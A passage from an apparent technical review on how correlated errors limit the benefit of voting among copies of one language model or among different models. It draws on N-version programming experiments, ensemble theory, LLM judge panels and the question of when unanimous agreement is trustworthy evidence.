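Bertalanič and Fortuna's main measure of effective size is the variety of answers, which differs from the effective number of votes. It is 2ᴴ, where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits. Thirty copies that divide evenly between two answers have an effective size of 2, whether or not either answer is right. On GSM-Hard, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective size of about 6 after self-correction but about 1.8 after debate. Much of the difference came from varied wrong answers. When they measured correlation in correctness instead, effective size reached a ceiling under every kind of revision.

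The law fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and condition closely, with an R² of at least 0.97 and a median of 0.999. The fit is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because any team with a roughly constant correlation follows a curve of this shape. In a harder test, the law was fitted only to teams of two, three and five, then used to predict the effective size of teams of seven to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A simpler formula with constant correlation did almost as well for Ministral-8B (6.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (14.1%). The exponent β is useful mainly for free-form mathematics, where variety keeps growing if the copies don't debate.

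Teams of larger and stronger models had a lower ceiling on effective size. After debate on MMLU-Hard, the effective size of a Qwen2.5 team could not exceed about 1.2 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.04 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length and scored 87.2% alone, had an effective size of 1.02. But accurate copies agree partly because they are right. Two independent voters who are each right 87% of the time agree on at least 76% of questions, so near-unanimity is weaker evidence of shared error among strong models than among weak ones.

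Bertalanič and Fortuna pooled copies of only one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model that they ran with minimal reasoning. It showed the same low ceiling. The September study included no model above 20 billion parameters. Neither study measures how much the strongest models of 2026 gain from voting among copies. The results for smaller models do not settle this, because long reasoning leaves more sampling noise for a vote to remove, while higher accuracy leaves fewer errors to correct.

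## When separately built systems can offset each other's errors

Software engineers faced the problem of identical copies long before language models existed. Running one program on three computers protects against a broken computer, but not against a mistake in the program, because all three repeat it. Their remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. With two programs, a disagreement can trigger a safe response instead, as in a Swedish railway system that engineers designed to turn signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

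Writing a program several times was expensive, so the method was mostly used in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The method's appeal depends on how often the versions fail together. If two programs fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, they fail together on one in a million.

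### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

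Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail: 551 caused exactly two to fail, 343 three, 242 four, and 119 between five and eight. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, about 127 inputs would have caused more than one to fail, and probably none would have affected three or more.

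Programmers who worked far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so chance alone would probably not have produced even one joint failure.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested only for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. In other cases, the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs triggered them.

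Redundancy still helped greatly. The average group of three programs, deciding by majority, failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly one seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that reliability varied widely among the groups, and that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

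Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual classroom exercise with small programs and too little testing. Their own study of six flight-control programs had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed out that the flight-control study had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They thought the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design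 that the programs had little room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of their critics. The group tested twenty programs that students had developed by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. All these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so they don't show how large the correlation between failures is in industrial software. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they tested, and that nobody should assume it in a system on which lives depend.

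### Why separate work leaves errors correlated

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers work in complete isolation. They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given specification, where θ(x) is the share that fails on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

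Now pick two programs separately and at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs. The first term is the value we would get if errors were independent. The second term can't be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

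The algebra is the same as for copies of one model, whose results are correlated because some questions are harder for that model than others. For separately built systems, the correlation comes from what most programmers find difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second program works in only about a third of the cases where the first fails.

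Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a system would need for its majority to fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, if each program fails on average on two in 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but seventeen are needed with a plausible variation in difficulty among inputs. Testing cannot easily show which figure applies to a real system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such high reliability.

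Adding programs can make the majority less reliable if more than half of the population fails on some inputs. Eckhardt and Lee prove that redundancy does no harm on average if such inputs are rare enough. For example, inputs on which 70% of programs fail must be no more common than inputs on which 30% fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann later put essentially the same condition on voters in their competence-sensitive theorem.

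### Two methods with different weaknesses

So far, both programs have come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from two development methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Airbus imposed differences of this sort on the teams that wrote flight-control software for its A320. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. One program from each method fails on input x with probability θA(x)θB(x), so over all inputs

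P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance has replaced the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Programs from method A fail on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, or 10% overall. The table pairs one such program with partners that also fail on 10% of inputs overall but differ in which inputs they tend to fail on.

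| Partner's failure rate on each kind | Both fail, first kind | Both fail, second kind | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% and 2% (also from method A) | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| 14% and 6% | 2.52% | 0.12% | 1.32% |
| 10% and 10% | 1.80% | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| 2% and 18% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail 1% of the time. The partner with the opposite weakness brings joint failures well below that, although it is no more accurate than the others. The partner in the second row shares some of A's difficulty, so the pair fails together more than 1% of the time, but less often than two programs from method A.

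A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. This is because the average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, so 2E[θAθB] is at most E[θA²] + E[θB²]. But a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs from the better method.

The formula applies directly to two language models, without any imagined population. Let aₖ and bₖ be the probabilities that models A and B answer question k wrongly. If the models answer separately, their sampling noise is independent, so both are wrong on question k with probability aₖbₖ. Over a set of questions, they are both wrong less often than independent models with the same average error rates exactly when the covariance of aₖ and bₖ is negative. Training the models separately doesn't guarantee this, because the questions A is more likely to get wrong must, on the whole, be ones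 B is less likely to get wrong.

A different model can be worth adding under a much weaker condition. The probability that two copies of A are both wrong is the average of aₖ². Replacing one copy with B lowers the rate of joint errors if the average of aₖbₖ is smaller, which is possible even when the covariance is positive. In effect, B has to do better than a second copy of A on the questions A tends to get wrong, and how well it does on A's easy questions hardly matters.

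Negative covariance is also harder to sustain in a large group, because three or more models can't all be opposites of one another. Since the variance of a sum is never negative, the average covariance between pairs of n models can't fall below −v/(n − 1), where v is the average variance of their difficulties. The limit is −v with two models, −v/2 with three, and almost zero with a hundred, so a large group can't do much better than independence.

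Three models can offset each other's errors when they are weak on different kinds of question. Suppose there are three equally common kinds, and each model is wrong on 24% of one kind and 3% of the other two, with a different weak kind for each model. Each model is then wrong 10% of the time overall. A majority of the three is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent models of equal accuracy and 5.0% for three copies of any one of them.

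### When a weaker member adds more

In practice, the models on offer differ in accuracy as well as in what they find difficult, so an operator may have to give up some of one for the other. For a majority vote among three on yes/no questions, the third member matters only where the first two disagree:

majority accuracy = P(first two both right) + P(first two disagree) · P(third right, given that they disagree)

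Suppose that two models are both right on 75% of questions, both wrong on 10%, and split on the remaining 15%, and that a third model is added so the majority can decide. If the third model is right on 85% of all questions but only half of the splits, the majority is right 82.5% of the time. If it is right on only 70% of all questions but four fifths of the splits, the majority is right 87% of the time. The less accurate model's many errors on questions that the other two both get right don't change the majority's answer, because the other two outvote it.

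In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study how to choose such a group from a larger pool. They prove that if models err independently and each is better than chance, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Choosing a weaker model over a more accurate one can therefore help only when the models' errors are correlated.

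Their selection method starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the already chosen models provide. They tested it on twelve models, using yes/no questions made from medical exam questions. The method first chose two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, which were right 83% and 82% of the time. It then chose Qwen3-235b, kimi-k2 and Gemini-2.5-flash, which were right between 73% and 77% of the time, over more accurate OpenAI models.

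This group of five had an error rate of 16.3%. The five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as GPT-5-chat alone, so the other four added practically nothing. Choosing models mainly for being different did no better. A rule that penalized similar answers more heavily picked a model with 66% accuracy as its second member, and the group's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

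The gain of 0.7 percentage points is small, and including all twelve models made the results worse. Turkmen and colleagues used examples to estimate how likely each pattern of model answers was to occur when the correct answer was "yes" or "no". Five models can produce 32 patterns, but twelve can produce 4,096, which is too many to estimate from about 6,700 examples. An operator who wants to use the differences between models therefore needs enough questions with known answers to measure them.

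### The error floor

Positive correlation sets a limit that no number of models can overcome. To calculate it, Turkmen and colleagues assume that each model has a hidden score on every question,

Z = √r · U + √(1 − r) · ξ

U is the part of the hidden score that all the models share, and each model has its own ξ. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A model is wrong when its score falls below a cutoff, which is set so that the probability of this equals the model's error rate ε. The latent correlation r is the correlation between two models' hidden scores, and it is usually higher than the error correlation ρ for the same models.

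In a very large group, the ξ parts push as many models up as down. More than half of the models are therefore wrong exactly when the shared part, √r · U, is itself below the cutoff. The probability of this is

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, the floor is 4.6% if r is 0.25, 12.8% if r is 0.55, and 17.3% if r is 0.8. The middle value of r is the average among the twelve models in the medical test.

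Turkmen and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, even the best possible way of combining the votes can't reduce the error below the floor. The proof assumes that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. Their selection method is meant to lower the correlation by choosing models from different families.

### Voting thresholds

A group can also change how many votes it requires. Many committees of AI agents approve or reject things such as code changes, and approving a bad one and rejecting a good one are often not equally harmful. Requiring a unanimous vote to approve blocks more bad changes but also more good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, ask which threshold is best when errors are correlated, possibly more strongly on bad cases than on good ones.

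Such a difference can make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose five reviewers each approve a good change with probability 0.8, independently. A fifth of bad changes contain a flaw that none of the reviewers can see, so all five approve. Each reviewer mistakenly approves the other bad changes with probability 0.1, also independently. A unanimous approval then occurs on 33% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, so it is weak evidence that a change is good. A vote of four to one in favor occurs on 41% of good changes but only 0.04% of bad ones, because the single objection rules out a flaw that no reviewer can see.

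Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between the models' errors, then predicted the losses of various committees on the other half. Predictions that included the correlations explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

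The effect on decisions was smaller. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 on the paper's scale. Choosing the threshold according to the costs of the two kinds of mistake, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.5. Taking the correlations into account changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only to 50.8. More than four fifths of the improvement came from considering costs, which doesn't require measuring any correlation. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for estimation, so the benefit might be smaller on unfamiliar work.

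### When each firm chooses for itself

An operator who assembles a committee can trade some accuracy for independence, but separate organizations may have no reason to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a shared algorithm. They show that the firms may all choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet make worse hires overall than if they had all kept their own evaluators.

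For example, suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates. Two of the candidates are equally good and one is bad. Human evaluators rank the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 60% of the time. The algorithm ranks the bad candidate first 2% of the time, second 32% and last 66%, so it is better at picking a single candidate.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, and one of them gets the bad candidate 34% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses second has a fresh ranking of the two remaining candidates, and one of the firms gets the bad candidate only 32.5% of the time. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm, because using it lowers that firm's own chance of hiring the bad candidate, whatever the other firm does.

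The loss in this example is only 1.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

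## How often different language models make the same mistake

How much a group gains from mixing differently trained models depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong and, when a question has several wrong options, how often they choose the same one.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models on two public leaderboards gave the same wrong answer. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and calculated the share on which both picked the same option.

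When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

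Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so an operator who used both would probably have expected them to make different mistakes.

In a regression on pairs of Hugging Face models, agreement was 6.6 points higher when the models had the same developer and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, and accuracy mattered more. According to the regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

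These shared errors distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. Weaker models got credit for repeating the grader's mistakes, so their accuracy looked too high, especially if they came from the same company as the grader. More accurate models looked worse than they were because the grader marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

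Correlation between models also matters when nobody combines their answers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may be unqualified, and the models may be right to agree on them. But when errors are correlated, if one model misjudges an applicant, the others are more likely to do so too.

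Counting only joint errors avoids the problem that accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with it by adjusting overall agreement for the models' accuracy. Chance-adjusted measures usually take the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes/no questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, the formula gives 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure by Goel and colleagues also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. It can therefore detect when two models lean towards the same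 wrong option, even if both choose the right one. Goel and colleagues, too, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Developers use this kind of panel to grade model outputs. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The 1,000 pairs included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the people.

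The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine such judges count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 items and were divided between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

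Using judges from seven developers made little difference. Judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

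Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason first lowered the figure to 1.94. Among copies of one model, by contrast, the models that reasoned had the lower error correlation. This may be because reasoning adds random variation between copies but leads different models towards the same mistaken argument. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but did not test this separately.

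Kohli also estimates that human panels provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar tasks. The comparison favours the humans because Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of human labels, rather than following individual annotators, and the majority of that pool also defined the correct answer.

### Which differences predict fewer joint failures

Tieman and Markou looked in ordinary text for a better guide to independence than the developer's name. They compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks, and each model answered every question five times. To measure joint failure, they took the cases in which at least one model in a pair was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then adjusted this share for chance with the formula above.

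To measure how different two models were, they collected about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts that had nothing to do with the benchmarks. They first compared the responses by meaning, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its content. They also compared the responses by compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

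distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

This distance is near 0 if one text adds almost nothing to the other, and near 1 if they have no patterns in common. Two texts can seem different just because one contains more punctuation or numerals. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the characters in every response, recalculated the distances, and removed the part of the original distance that was predictable from the scrambled texts. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

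Pairs of models that differed more in this respect had fewer joint failures on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning. Excess joint failure was 0.167 in the group of pairs that differed least and 0.086 in the group that differed most. For differences in meaning, the corresponding figures were 0.141 and 0.139, so those differences predicted almost nothing. Two models' responses on everyday topics can therefore be quite different in meaning even if the models often fail on the same benchmark questions.

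A rank correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, so it is too weak to predict much about any particular pair. The result also depends on the scrambling step, because greater unadjusted compression distance was associated with slightly more joint failure. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams chosen by this method vote more accurately.

The chance adjustment also does not remove the effect of hard questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer in about 11% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If instead both are wrong on 20% of questions because those questions are hard, the share is 30%, and the adjusted score is 0.22. The entire increase comes from failing on the same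 questions, even though the two models are no more likely than any other pair to choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

### Hard questions, attractive options and faulty keys

Different models may make the same mistakes because some items are hard, so a study should rule out difficulty before attributing those mistakes to similarity between the models. Kohli used human disagreement to sort items into three levels of difficulty, then simulated independent judges that made as many errors as the real ones at each level. The simulated majority was right on 94% of the items, and the real majority on 72%. Kohli concludes that difficulty explains only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when items are sorted into ten levels.

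Those percentages depend on how one measures difficulty, since the sentence pairs that people disagree about may not be the ones that models tend to get wrong. If difficulty were measured separately for each item, as each model's probability of error on it, difficulty would explain the entire gap, because models that answer separately are independent once the question is fixed. Kohli's comparison does show that the models tend to get much the same items wrong, and that these are often not the items people disagree about. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people had agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 votes.

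Attractive wrong options can also make independent models agree. The one-in-three baseline for HELM assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. If 75% of errors instead went to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong option 59.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). This is almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found, so the wording of the questions could explain their figure without any further similarity between the models. In a vote, an option that attracts most of the models will win whatever the reason.

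Models can agree because of where an option appears in the list. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 16% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer on only 35% of 48 questions.

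Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, using a baseline that preserved how often each model chose each answer letter when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (71%), compared with an expected 38%. The observed and expected rates were 67% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the difference for Opus could be due to chance. Preferences for certain letters explain only part of the agreement. But the samples are very small, and the baseline doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

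Models can appear to make the same mistake when the answer key is wrong and they agree on the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One asked about an official resolution that the prompt did not include. Manrique and colleagues consider another ambiguous and a third a matter of contested doctrine. In each of the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none". Only one model correctly answered a further question, which had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

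Faulty answer keys may also help explain why accurate models seem more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions. Those questions account for at most a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of questions, but up to two fifths for a model marked wrong on only 5%. Accurate models will tend to agree on those questions because they all give the true answer. The regression by Kim and colleagues can't separate this effect from genuine similarity.

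Fortuna and Bertalanič tested ten models on Fermi problems. The average correlation between two models' biases across questions was 0.63, and all ten models erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the questions. When they excluded questions with implausible reference answers, the correlation fell to 0.41 and the share to 19.1%. The exclusion may overcorrect, so the true correlation could lie between the two values. Even 19.1% is far above the 0.2% expected if the models erred independently and were equally likely to err in either direction.

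### Whether mixing models pays

In most tests, a vote among different models is much more accurate than the average model in the group but less accurate than the best one. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Group | Average member | Best member | Majority or plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 32 | 42 | 40 |
| Best team of five from eight models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61 | 87 | 83 |
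| Nine judges of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 68 | 72 | 72 |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 75 | 91 | 84 |

To choose the second team, Fortuna and Bertalanič tried all 56 combinations of five models from a pool of eight, picked the one that was most accurate on half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. They did this for ten different divisions of the questions. The team usually included gpt-oss-20b, which scored 3.4 to 4.3 points higher alone than the team did in all ten tests. The members' errors had an average correlation of 0.37, so the five models were worth about two independent votes.

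Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative, although Manrique and colleagues conclude from their result that it does not. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, better than 11 of the 15 models and almost ten percentage points above their average, so voting is much better on average than picking one of them at random. But Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%, so someone who already knows which model is best would do better to use that model.

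Correlated errors still make a majority vote less accurate. Fifteen independent voters with the same accuracies as the models would reach a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. At least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The 87% figure partly reflects small numbers, because a question that only one model missed may count as complete agreement.

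Unequal ability also helps explain why the votes were less accurate than the best member, since a simple vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped in Kohli's experiment, raising accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four tasks, neither this method nor one that estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. On three of those tasks, the best judge alone beat both methods. Kohli identified that judge from the same answers used to score it, which slightly overstates its accuracy, but its lead of 6.5 points over the majority on one of the tasks is too large to be due to chance.

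Averaging estimates from five different models reduced the error by 26%, compared with only about 6% on average for five copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič had the five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer the Fermi problems once each and took the geometric mean. The average absolute log-error was 1.95 for a single model, 1.80 for the best of the five and 1.45 for the combined estimate. The combined estimate was also more accurate than Qwen3-14B, the most accurate single model in the test, whose error was 1.59.

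Different models can offset each other's biases on a question, which copies of one model cannot do. If the models' biases are equally large and average zero across questions, averaging the answers of very many models leaves a share of the squared bias equal to the correlation between their biases. With the correlation of 0.63 above, averaging could remove 37% of the squared bias, and with 0.41 it could remove 59%.

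Mixing models may have helped with estimates but not votes partly because the five models were less evenly matched in the voting tests. There, the best model was right about a third more often than the average member, so the others' votes could lower its accuracy considerably. On the Fermi problems, the best member's error was only 8% below the average. A team of equally strong models might also beat its best member in a vote, and the team that Turkmen and colleagues selected for medical questions did so by a small margin. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested estimation on only one benchmark.

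### What agreement is worth

People often trust an answer more when several models agree on it, but how much more they should trust it depends on how correlated the models' errors are. In the 70/30 question mix used earlier, a copy is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of yes/no questions and 0.2 on the rest. In a group of nine copies, all nine are right on 0.7 × 0.9⁹ = 27.1% of questions and all nine are wrong on 0.3 × 0.8⁹ = 4.0%. When all nine agree, they are therefore right with probability 27.1/(27.1 + 4.0), or about 0.87.

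Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the corresponding formula for K independent advisers with competence p:

probability that a unanimous verdict is right = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ]

When independent advisers with the copies' average competence of 0.69 all agree, the probability that they are right is 0.83 for two advisers, 0.92 for three, and more than 0.999 for nine. Agreement among nine copies is therefore better evidence than agreement between two independent advisers, but worse than agreement among three.

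Kohli's nine judges from seven developers gave a similar result. They all agreed on 31.9% of the items, and these unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimous verdicts were more reliable. But they were still wrong on about one item in eleven, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

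#### Disagreement among good advisers

Independent advisers rarely agree completely. Nine with a competence of 0.69 would be unanimous on only 3.5% of questions, whereas the nine copies are unanimous on 31%. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side. With q = 1 − p, the probability of a split among K independent advisers is

P(split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

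The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is split on 61% of questions. A user who treated every split as a warning would distrust many verdicts that are almost certainly correct.

As the panel grows, the probabilities of a correct majority and of a split both approach 1, and the advisers' competence p determines which does so faster. The probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ, and the probability of a unanimous or nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like pᴷ. The two rates are equal when 4q = p, which means p = 0.8. Below that competence, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. This first happens with six advisers at p = 0.6 and with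 14 at p = 0.7. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so this is no reason to consult fewer advisers.

The reliability of a split panel's verdict depends on the margin. If the advisers are independent and equally competent, each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other, so an eight-to-six verdict is as reliable as a two-to-nil one. If each adviser is right with probability 0.7, either verdict is right with probability 0.845.

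An operator can also look for too little disagreement. Nine independent advisers with a competence of 0.69 split on 82% of questions, but nine copies facing the 70/30 mix split on only 33%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit", and recommend adjusting for question difficulty and unequal accuracy before treating it as evidence of dependence. For these copies, the adjustment would remove the whole deficit, because they answer any given question independently. Yet their unanimous verdicts would be right only 87% of the time for a user who can't tell the hard questions from the easy ones.

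#### Suspicious unanimity

A unanimous verdict can become less likely to be right as more agents vote. The next table gives the probability that it is right for independent voters and for copies of the three imaginary models compared earlier. A single agent is right 69% of the time in every row.

| Competence across yes/no questions | 3 agree | 9 agree | 30 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 on every question | 0.92 | above 0.999 | nearly 1 |
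| 0.95 on 60%, 0.30 on 40% | 0.79 | 0.96 | nearly 1 |
| 0.90 on 70%, 0.20 on 30% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 on 80%, 0.05 on 20% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the model is more consistent when it is wrong than when it is right. On its easier questions, each copy has a 15% chance of error, so 30 copies rarely all agree. On its harder questions, each copy gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, so they all agree much more often. If all 30 copies agree, they are therefore probably wrong, whereas if they split 25 to 5, the majority is right with probability 0.98.

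This model also gained the most from majority voting in the earlier comparison. Most of its correct majorities include a few dissenting votes, so an operator could find that voting works well overall and still be wrong to trust unanimous votes the most.

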